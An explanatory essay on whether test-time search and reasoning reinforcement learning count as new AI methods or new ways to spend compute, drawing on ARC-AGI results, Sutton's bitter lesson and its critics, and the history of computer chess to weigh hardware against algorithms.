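# Test-time search and reasoning reinforcement learning: new methods or new ways to spend compute?

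## What are these techniques, and what would make one a new method or a new compute axis?

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's language model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called the o3 result "a genuine breakthrough" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Pfister and Jud (2025) instead attributed it to "the extensive use of computing power" in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*.

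The disagreement extends to techniques that AI developers took up from late 2024 onwards. Some systems search among many candidate answers before giving one. Others have learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing, and a few adjust their own weights during a test. The classification of these techniques matters for forecasting AI progress, because forecasters would draw different conclusions from a benchmark result depending on whether it came from a new idea or more compute.

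### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which researchers usually use as the baseline for measuring what later training adds.

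In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens the tendencies behind the attempts that earned a reward. In an older form, the reward reflects human preferences between outputs. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards instead uses an automatic check, such as comparing the model's numerical answer to a maths problem with the known answer or running its program against tests.

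Developers use this kind of training to produce reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave a justification for each clue. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and answered "coffee bean".

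Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering. A longer chain of thought uses more of it because every extra token requires computation. Taking more samples also uses more. When ARC Prize increased the o3 preview's samples per puzzle from 6 to 1,024, which took about 172 times the computation, its score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%.

### Where each technique spends its computation

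Test-time search uses all its compute while answering and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish two ways of doing it. A system can write many complete answers and then pick one, by majority vote or with a verifier (any procedure that judges whether an answer is right). Or it can score unfinished answers, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. They class lengthening a single chain of thought separately, because a model with only one chain can recover from an early mistake only by revising its reasoning further along that chain. Outsiders do not know which of these o3 used. ARC Prize described a guided search over possible chains of thought, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

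Reasoning reinforcement learning uses compute during training, when the model makes many attempts at problems whose solutions can be checked. It also increases the compute used to answer each question later, because the trained model writes more. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that this stage "gobbled up" compute that laboratories had meant for pre-training. According to him, the models of 2025 were about the same size as their predecessors but had much longer reinforcement learning runs.

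Test-time training updates a model's weights on the problem it is trying to solve. An ARC-AGI puzzle comes with a few solved examples, and a system can train briefly on those before it attempts the unsolved grid. This uses compute at test time, as search does, but the compute goes to training, so the technique is hard to classify. Hariri and colleagues, for example, define test-time scaling for a fixed model, which excludes test-time training.

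### The counterfactual test

Three tests help distinguish a new method from a new compute axis. The counterfactual test is whether the old method, without the technique, would have reached the same result with more compute. If it would have, with an amount of compute somebody could plausibly assemble, the technique saved compute. If it would not, there is a good case for calling the technique a new method.

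ARC Prize applied this test to o3 when it wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Past scaling gives the claim some support. Developers scaled up base models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the best ARC-AGI scores stayed around 34% over that period. This is strong evidence about the compute budgets that developers tried, but only suggestive evidence about larger ones.

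Larger pre-training runs may not even be possible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It warned that if the answer is very large, there may not be enough text for such a run. In practice, then, it is hard to tell whether more pre-training could never match a reasoning model or could match it only with a run nobody could carry out.

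The verdict also depends on which old method is the baseline. Pre-training alone looks unable to reach o3's score. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that a basic brute-force search through small programs could have scored 49% as early as 2020, and o3's gain over that score is much smaller than its gain over pre-training alone.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The counterfactual test has a numerical form, the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it as follows. Take a model trained with compute C under the old method and note its score. Add the technique and note the new, higher score. Then estimate C′, the training compute that the old method would need to reach that higher score unaided. The gain is the ratio of the two:

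compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of compute, using a new technique, answers 60% of the questions on a test. Models trained the old way need 10 units to reach 60%. The new technique's gain is 10x.

If the new technique also made every answer take fifty times as much compute to produce, the gain would still be 10x, because the ratio counts only training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore report the compute used to run the model separately, and the increase can be large. Having a verifier choose among 100 candidate solutions gave a gain of more than 26x on one maths benchmark, but multiplied the compute per answer by 200. Leaving this out of the ratio is a serious omission for test-time techniques, because the dispute is about the extra compute they use to answer.

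The ratio also depends on the benchmark and the family of models. Teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a large increase in pre-training would, but not improve its essays. The ratio measures the size of an advance but not its kind, because it expresses every improvement in units of compute, whatever the cause. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 10x for early reasoning models on three maths and science benchmarks could therefore reflect either a new method or a new way to spend compute.

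### The curve test

The curve test looks at a whole range of budgets instead of a single result. Plot a model's score S against its training compute F. In the simple form that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) works with, the relation is a straight line once compute is on a logarithmic scale:

S = k · log F + b

A technique that raises b lifts the whole line. Its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every budget, so a small laboratory benefits from it as much as a large one. A technique that raises k makes the line steeper, so its gain grows with the budget. For example, if the slope becomes a third steeper and the two lines meet at 1 unit of compute, the old method needs F^(4/3) units to match a model trained with the new method on F units. The gain is therefore F^(1/3), which is 10x at a thousand units and 100x at a million.

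The curve seems to have steepened at least once in the history of language models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small networks of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute under either design. Most of the later refinements they tested lifted the curve without steepening it. Their largest network had about 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, so their conclusions about large models are extrapolations. An earlier statistical analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found negligible changes in slope. The 2025 experiments are better evidence on this point because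 they vary one thing at a time, but they do not settle it.

A technique can also leave the old curve unchanged and add a new one that plots performance against a different kind of computation. Hariri and colleagues define such a curve for test-time compute by holding the model fixed, varying the budget for answering, and recording the average score. A compute axis here means a kind of computation that one can increase on its own with a regular effect on performance. Karpathy calls thinking time "a whole new knob", and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved steadily along two such axes, reinforcement learning and time spent thinking. To test the o3 preview, ARC Prize had to set a number of samples as well as a level of reasoning effort, and its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes the sample count as an apparent second axis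 of test-time compute.

Requiring a "regular effect" rules out some ways of using compute. If a system picks its answer with a flawed verifier, adding candidates also adds wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and accuracy can fall. Hariri and colleagues therefore allow for scaling curves that turn downward.

### The generality test

A technique passes the generality test if its designers did not build their own knowledge of the task into it. The test comes from Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods able to use ever more computation have, in the long run, beaten methods that encode human understanding of a domain. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. In his view, a technique that passes the test is an example of progress through growing computation, however novel it is.

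Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards passes this test fairly well. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models "spontaneously" develop problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth over it. Someone still has to write the check that decides which answers earn a reward, but recognizing a right answer takes much less knowledge than finding one.

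The o3 preview is a less clear case. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the scores. It is debatable whether practice puzzles count as built-in knowledge, because they are examples rather than rules for solving puzzles.

Pfister and Jud raise a related objection about the kind of task a method works on. They argue that every ARC-AGI rule combines operations from a small, finite set, and that a solver can check any guess against the solved examples before submitting it. Massive trial and error works well under those conditions but badly where a wrong attempt has consequences. Their example is a coffee machine, where pressing the wrong combination of buttons spoils the drink. So a method can use no human knowledge about its task and still need the task to be unusually convenient in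 these ways.

### When the tests disagree

The tests can disagree. Brute-force program search on ARC-AGI passes the counterfactual test if pre-training is the old method, because years of larger base models came nowhere near the 49% that the search could have scored. It fails the generality test because it runs through grid operations that people wrote for these puzzles. A better optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the weights) passes the generality test because it contains no knowledge of any task, but it fails the counterfactual test. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the choice between two common optimisers only lifted the curve, by a factor of less than two, so anyone with twice the compute budget could have done without the better one. Most people would still call a better optimiser a new method.

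Long reasoning could be both a new method and a new compute axis if spending compute in a new way lets it reach results that pre-training could not. Commentators have described o1 in both ways, and the two descriptions are compatible. Epoch AI calls it "a major algorithmic innovation", while *o1 a technical primer* presents it as "a new frontier of the bitter lesson", meaning another case where the gains come from more computation.

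It is even harder to divide credit between method and compute when each depends on the other. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A rises from 10 to 100 and T from 4 to 20, which raises capability from 16 to 400. If compute grows first, capability goes from 16 to 200, and the better algorithms then add another 200. If the algorithms improve first, capability stays at 16, and the whole gain appears to come from compute. The credit each receives therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the start and end points are the same. The appendix adds that developers may have ended up with algorithms that favour large budgets because their budgets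 were growing, and that with fixed budgets they might have found different ones.

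## Does the bitter lesson count search and reasoning training in its favour?

Commentators who attribute the gains of o1 and its successors to computation often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, the essay on which the generality test is based. The essay's argument is more specific than "more compute wins", and its author has doubts about whether language models fit that argument.

### What Sutton claimed

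Sutton published the essay in March 2019, looking back over 70 years of AI research. His explanation for the victories of general methods over hand-built knowledge is economic. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, but researchers mostly work as if their supply of it were fixed. On a fixed budget, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Within a few years far more computation becomes available, and the systems that can use it pull ahead. He gives four cases:

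- In chess, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- In Go, researchers spent years trying to get by with less search, and succeeded about 20 years after chess by combining search with learning from self-play, in which a program plays against itself.
- In speech recognition, statistical models in the 1970s beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
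- In computer vision, neural networks that learn what to look for replaced programs that searched for edges and other features that researchers had chosen.

Sutton sees the same sequence in each case. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and always helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that scales up search and learning. He therefore advises researchers to build in only the methods by which a system can discover things like space, objects or symmetries, and not their own ideas about them.

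### The case for reasoning models as the next instance

Before o1, developers of language models had mostly scaled learning and neglected search. Noam Brown of OpenAI points out in his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that training costs had grown rapidly while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny. He presents reasoning models as a new dimension for scaling.

A long chain of thought gives a language model a simple form of search. The model can try an approach, notice that it has failed and try another, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits lead to correct answers. Nobody has to write a separate search program or specify when the model should turn back. The technique therefore uses both methods Sutton recommends, search and learning, and adds another way to use more compute.

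Brown's precedents come from games. In 2015 his team's poker program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands. Until then, research groups had competed largely by building bigger models of the game. Brown's group turned to planning during play, and its next program, Libratus, beat top professionals in 2017. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength only with search during play.

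Language models needed their own way to use extra computation, and generality alone was not enough. Majority voting works on any question with a short answer, but Brown says its gains flatten out before 100 samples. Sutton argues for methods that keep improving as computation grows, so majority voting fits his argument poorly even though it uses no knowledge of the task. Brown ends his slides by quoting Sutton's sentence about search and learning.

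High scores for o1 are still only part of the evidence needed for the argument. In each of Sutton's cases, an approach built on human knowledge also lost. Here, that approach would be training on solutions and judgements written by people. Silver and Sutton (2025) make such a comparison in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, ahead of approaches that relied more on human data. Silver and Sutton also credit DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with replacing expert solutions with self-generated ones in mathematics written in ordinary language. These results are better evidence for the lesson than o1's scores alone, although AlphaProof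 still started with human proofs.

### Sutton's own doubts

In a September 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that language models do not follow the bitter lesson. Sutton was more reserved, calling it "an interesting question" because language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

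Patel objected that developers could start with a language model and use later computation to learn from experience, which is close to what reasoning training does. Sutton agreed that people could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable methods afterwards. But he said this has always turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to the human knowledge, though he admitted he was speculating about the reason.

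He was more favourable to reinforcement learning on mathematics, because a model searching for a proof has a goal, which in his view a model predicting text lacks. But he compared this to planning with known rules, not to learning how the physical world behaves. On that view, success in mathematics is weak evidence that the same training will work where nobody can supply the rules.

Silver and Sutton also object that developers designed existing reasoning methods to imitate human thought, when human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for computation. A model trained on human reasoning may also inherit its errors. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms.

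This objection applies most to models that learn from human-written reasoning. It applies less to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where training strengthens whatever produces answers that pass a check. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work both as an example of a model that thinks in language and as a sign of the shift they want. Later results suggest that human language is less of a handicap than they feared, at least in mathematics. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2024, and language models had reached gold by the time of Patel's interview. The problems and the computation differed, so this was not a controlled comparison.

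In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. They allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but he expects the finite supply of human text to hold them back. He has a commercial interest in this forecast because he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. Still, the view matches what he told Patel a year earlier.

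Reasoning training improves a model in a way that fits the bitter lesson, because the reinforcement learning stage can run on the model's own attempts. But those attempts come from a base model that learned from human writing, and this starting point fits the lesson badly.

### Where the human effort goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days in *A Better Lesson*. He disputes that the successful systems worked without human knowledge. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. Its designers built in the fact that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks argues that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

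Sutton had already granted part of this point. His essay lists convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. But this is in tension with the essay's later advice against building in symmetries.

Brooks's broader objection is that human effort moves instead of disappearing. People who no longer write rules for recognising a stop sign must assemble and label huge training sets, choose a network architecture and design a training procedure. He calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand". The same objection applies to reasoning training. People collect problems with known answers, write the tests that check programs and decide which tasks the model should practise. Even if each check contains little knowledge, a large collection of graded tasks reflects many human decisions about what is worth learning.

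Javed, Sutton's co-founder, makes a similar argument about synthetic data, which is training examples generated by a program. He asks who would produce it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. Somebody has to decide which examples are good, so the method can grow only as fast as the supply of expert judgement. Javed wants to remove people from the process by letting agents learn from their own experience, whereas Brooks doubts that anyone can remove them.

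Brooks also wants researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including electricity. In 2019 he estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts and the human brain 20. One reader replied that a person needs about 10,000 hours to master a skill, so the total energy might be similar if a machine trains in hours or days. Brooks answered that children pick up many concepts in seconds, while some deep learning systems need millions of examples. Counting all the resources matters especially for test-time techniques, because the compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute used to produce each answer.

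Other replies tried to reconcile the two men's views. One commenter on Brooks's post wrote that both were right, and that the hard part is adding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. According to Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), Andy Kitchen's *A Meta Lesson* holds that progress needs both human ingenuity and massive computation.

Bailey thinks the two sides disagree about the purpose of the work. Early researchers chose chess because they assumed that a machine could master it only by thinking as people do. Search programs won without thinking that way, so they didn't achieve the original goal. Bailey suspects that any test precise enough to score a machine can be passed without achieving the goal behind it. If so, a win for search on a benchmark shows that search suits the benchmark, but researchers need separate evidence that it produces the broader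 ability the benchmark was meant to track.

### Why an instance of the lesson can still be a new method

Sutton's argument is about which kinds of method win, and someone has to invent those methods first. He wrote in 2019 that the older approaches lost once massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding such a means is research. He was more explicit in the 2026 podcast, saying "You need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation.

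He divides the credit for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, in the same way. He told Patel that it was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, but that its designers had also found a new way to search. Similarly, the planning technique that Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed for poker was a way to use more computation during play, but it also won a best paper award in 2017 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which suggests that their peers considered it a real invention.

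Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought could be new and still fit the bitter lesson well. Whether a technique is new depends on what researchers could do before it, while its fit with the lesson depends on where its knowledge comes from and how it responds to more computation. Two familiar arguments about o1 are therefore invalid: that it involved no breakthrough because it is just another case of the bitter lesson, and that growing computation does not explain its success because it was a breakthrough.

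### What would count against the lesson?

The bitter lesson covers so many successes that it may be impossible to contradict. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so he is not refuted if a method that relies on it does best today. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, complains in his notes on the essay that "ultimately" could mean five years, twenty or a hundred. He adds that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, combined search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them drawn from expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that a program learning purely from self-play would have lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

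Sutton counts the rise of language models as a success for scalable computation. He also told Patel that if systems that learn from experience overtake them, that will be another instance of the bitter lesson. Because both outcomes fit his view that each generation loses to one that relies less on human knowledge, neither gives the general claim much support. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

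A version that could fail would compare two systems on one task over a range of budgets fixed in advance. System H contains hand-built knowledge of the task, and system G does not. With the straight-line relation between score and the logarithm of compute, their scores are:

S_H = k_H · log F + b_H

S_G = k_G · log F + b_G

The built-in knowledge gives H a higher starting point, so b_H is greater than b_G. If Sutton is right, G has the steeper slope and overtakes H at the budget F* where

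log F* = (b_H − b_G) / (k_G − k_H)

Suppose H, a method that uses hand-built knowledge, scores 50% with 1 unit of compute and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase, while G, a general method, starts at 30% and gains 10. Both reach 70% at 10,000 units. If H also gains 10 points per tenfold increase, G never catches up and always needs 100 times as much compute to match H's score. The bitter lesson would then be false for that task over the range tested.

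The lines must also cross below the benchmark's maximum score. If H starts at 85% and G at 65%, with slopes of 5 and 10, the lines would cross at 105%. H would reach 100% before G caught up, so the test could not show which approach scales better.

Nielsen quotes two researchers who point to likely counterexamples to the bitter lesson. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist, says that some problems in lattice field theory, which models particles and forces on a grid, are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Learning without those symmetries seems to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

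That restriction is plausible. An exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so it need not become a hindrance as compute grows, whereas a rule of thumb about good chess positions can. But Cranmer and Rezende were reporting their experience and did not measure how the two approaches scale. Nielsen gives factoring large whole numbers as a counterexample to the lesson. He says better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more there than faster hardware. Few people would call factoring an AI problem, but Nielsen replies that the lesson is true by definition if AI means only the problems that resist human understanding.

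Results on ARC-AGI so far favour Sutton's view, since the o3 preview easily passed the estimated score of brute-force search through hand-written grid operations. However, the two approaches used very different amounts of compute, and later systems complicate the comparison further by combining learning with hand-built puzzle transformations. Scores from different years and compute budgets cannot show whether the general method improves more with added compute or simply had more of it.

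## What does computer chess show about crediting search, hardware or knowledge?

In chess, researchers can separate the effect of a method from that of computation more cleanly than on ARC-AGI, because old programs still run on new machines and new programs run on slow ones. Elo ratings also give them a common scale of strength, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%. Yet even with decades of ratings, estimates of the share of chess programs' improvement that came from faster hardware range from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

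### Shannon's two designs

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes two ways for a computer to choose a move. Both need an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position. Shannon's example gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The program looks ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards from those scores to choose a move.

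Programmers call this method of working backwards minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine positions to score. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. In Shannon's example those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1.

A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Shannon calculated that with about 30 legal moves in a position, looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. Even at a millionth of a second each, that takes more than 16 minutes per move. He expected such a program to be weak as well as slow, because it would stop after exactly three moves even if the players were halfway through exchanging queens.

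A type B program explores mainly forceful moves, such as checks, captures and threats, and follows them until the position is quiet enough to score. Shannon preferred this selective design, partly because human masters are selective too. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon still thought a computer should calculate more than a person does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising familiar situations.

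The first chess programs provide little evidence about which design was better, because they ran on machines of different speeds. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) list a type A program at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to search four half-moves (moves by one side) on a simplified 6×6 board and could beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 searched to the same depth in the full game in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. The IBM 704 was about four times as fast as the Los Alamos machine.

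Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and former world champion, took the selective approach furthest. His program, Pioneer, was meant to reproduce a master's reasoning by finding targets on the board and examining only the lines of play relevant to attacking or defending them. He worked on it for many years, but it never became a serious competitor.

### Why full-width search won

Type B programs were the more popular kind until the 1970s, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Their weakness was in selecting plausible moves to search. If the selection left out a strong reply, the program could play a move that allowed it. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University gave up selective search in 1973 for their program Chess 4.0, which examined every move to a given depth. Its successor, Chess 4.5, did well enough to persuade David Levy that it was time for a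 formal match. Levy, a chess master, had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years.

Faster machines and alpha-beta pruning both made full-width search practical. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* credits alpha-beta and its refinements for the success of "brute force" from the 1970s onwards. Alpha-beta skips positions that cannot affect the decision. In Shannon's example, the program has already found a move for White worth +1. If the first reply to White's second move leads to a score of −7, the program can drop that move, because the other two replies cannot make it better for White. If the same happens with the third move, the program scores five positions instead of nine and still chooses the move that minimax would choose.

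With b legal moves in every position and an even depth of d half-moves, minimax scores b^d positions. Alpha-beta in the best case scores

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

With 35 moves per position and a search depth of 8, minimax scores about 2.25 trillion positions, while alpha-beta scores about 3 million at best. To achieve that saving, the program has to try the strongest move first every time. If it always tries the weakest first, it saves nothing. With alpha-beta, Shannon's type A program would have needed about 54,000 evaluations per move at best, which would have taken a twentieth of a second instead of 16 minutes.

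By the curve test, alpha-beta makes the curve steeper. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 5.9 (the square root of 35) instead of 35, so the same budget reaches about twice the depth. At a budget of 3 million positions, the compute-equivalent gain is about 750,000x. Real programs seem to have come close to the factor of 5.9. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports an estimate by Levy and Monroe Newborn that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper.

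In the 1970s, Ken Thompson measured how much each extra level of search improved play. He played versions of his program Belle against each other, changing only the search depth. Grace reports that each level added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. The gains shrank above 2,000, at around seven levels. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000, so the experiment covered most of the range that mattered at the time.

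Together, the two estimates show how much the value of faster hardware depends on the algorithm. If each extra level of search adds 200 points and requires six times the speed, a tenfold increase in speed adds about 257 points. Without alpha-beta, each level would require 35 times the speed, and the same increase would add about 130 points. So about half of what faster hardware contributed in this range depended on alpha-beta. Alpha-beta also passes the generality test, because it contains no chess knowledge and works in any two-player game of this kind.

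### Was Deep Blue massive search?

IBM's Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Kasparov. It was a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each carrying 16 chips built only to play chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives each chip's speed as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu, who helped build the machine, calls speed important but "secondary". He thought a newer chip could search 30 million positions a second, and suggested that it might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

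*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists three reasons for the victory besides the chips and the parallel hardware: a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Search extensions follow some lines further than others. Shannon had proposed something similar for his type B program, so Deep Blue was not a pure type A machine.

Nielsen mentions the evaluation function's roughly 8,000 features. The designers wanted the chip to include every evaluation term from the chess books, along with terms to correct each known weakness of computer play. They also left room to add more if new weaknesses appeared.

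Sutton credits Deep Blue's victory to "massive, deep search", and he is right that this worked better than using knowledge to replace search. Botvinnik and others wanted to use knowledge to select the few lines a program should examine, and none of their programs reached a world champion's level. But Deep Blue also used knowledge to judge the positions at the end of each line. Its alpha-beta search was a general method, while its evaluation function and chips were highly specialised for chess.

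Deep Blue's match against Kasparov cannot show how much search, hardware and knowledge each contributed. Nobody knows how Deep Blue would have done with Shannon's simple formula, or with its full evaluation function at a hundredth of the speed. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) attributes the success of game-playing programs to better understanding of the problems, major algorithmic insights and great advances in hardware, but does not say how much each contributed.

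### Dividing the Elo points

Grace tried to divide the credit by comparing the best programs' rating gains with estimates of what faster hardware should have added. In the rating lists she collected, which cover about four decades, those programs gained around 50 points a year. She attributed roughly half of the gains to hardware, but describes the estimates as very noisy.

One reason for the noise is that hardware and software often changed together. In 2008 the organisers of a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. At about the same time, a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating jumped, but the new computers do not seem to explain all of the increase. The average program on the list gained only about 120 points from the change of hardware, and other lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a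 jump when Deep Rybka 3 arrived.

Levy and Newborn gave hardware nearly all the credit for progress in computer chess between 1978 and 1989. They found that the best rating rose 200 points with each extra level of search that faster machines allowed. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that software barely improved in 11 years. In later versions of Rybka, software improvements added about 200 points on equivalent hardware.

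The blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* reports that, in a test on the same machine, the latest version of Robert Hyatt's program Crafty was 360 points stronger than one from 1995. The post estimates that computers became about 1,000 times faster over roughly the same period, or ten doublings. At 80 points per doubling, hardware would have added 800 points, about two thirds of the total gain. The blogger had also heard a figure of 100 points per doubling, which would raise the hardware share to nearly three quarters.

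The gain from doubling a chess engine's speed depends on how fast it was to begin with. In one set of matches between copies of the same engine, doubling the search from 8,000 to 16,000 positions a move added 237 rating points, while doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Hardware therefore gets more of the credit if the comparison starts from a slow machine.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, would have matched Deep Blue on a 486-DX4, a personal computer processor from 1994. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he tested Stockfish 8, which had a rating of 3,400 under tournament conditions and still reached about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. He concluded that better algorithms were worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor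 of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

By the counterfactual test, defeating Kasparov required either a supercomputer or software that nobody had yet written. That software also depended on hardware, because Stockfish's developers could test their ideas with far more computation than anyone had in 1994. Hippke's result also depends on the kind of engine, since he found that neural-network engines lose more strength on slow machines than classical engines do.

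Hippke then reversed the comparison in *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) and found that Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 (2021). Good consumer processors became only about eight times faster in those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute added 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 when they played each other, so he credits compute with 30% to 50% of the progress.

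This calculation probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps come from comparisons on equal hardware, so they measure only software progress, and the 189 points from faster processors should be added to them. Hardware then contributed 189 of 568 points (a third) by the rating list and 189 of 820 (23%) by direct play. The large difference between the two gaps also shows that matches between versions of one program are an unreliable guide, because they exaggerate improvements that matter less against other opponents.

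The direction of the test can matter even more. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches between an old and a new engine. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new one needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old one needs to compete. Hypothetically, the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute. Software progress would then be worth a factor of 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second.

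Such a difference would arise if programmers design engines for the computers they have. A technique that helps only in deep searches looks useless on a slow machine, and an old engine may be unable to make good use of a fast machine. The apparent size of the software gain would then depend on the baseline hardware.

The highest estimate of hardware's share comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The paper plots the Elo ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of computing power. A tenfold increase in power was associated with a gain of 242 points, close to the 257 implied by the Belle experiment. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and the paper attributes the remaining 12% to other factors, such as algorithms that improved independently.

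The 88% is not a measure of hardware's share of the progress, because hardware and software both improved over those six decades and a graph with only computing power on one axis also credits it with the software gains. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that computing power "(and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)" accounts for most of the improvement. They also measure computing power in chess as positions searched per second, so a programmer who makes the evaluation function run twice as fast on the same machine appears to have doubled the computing power.

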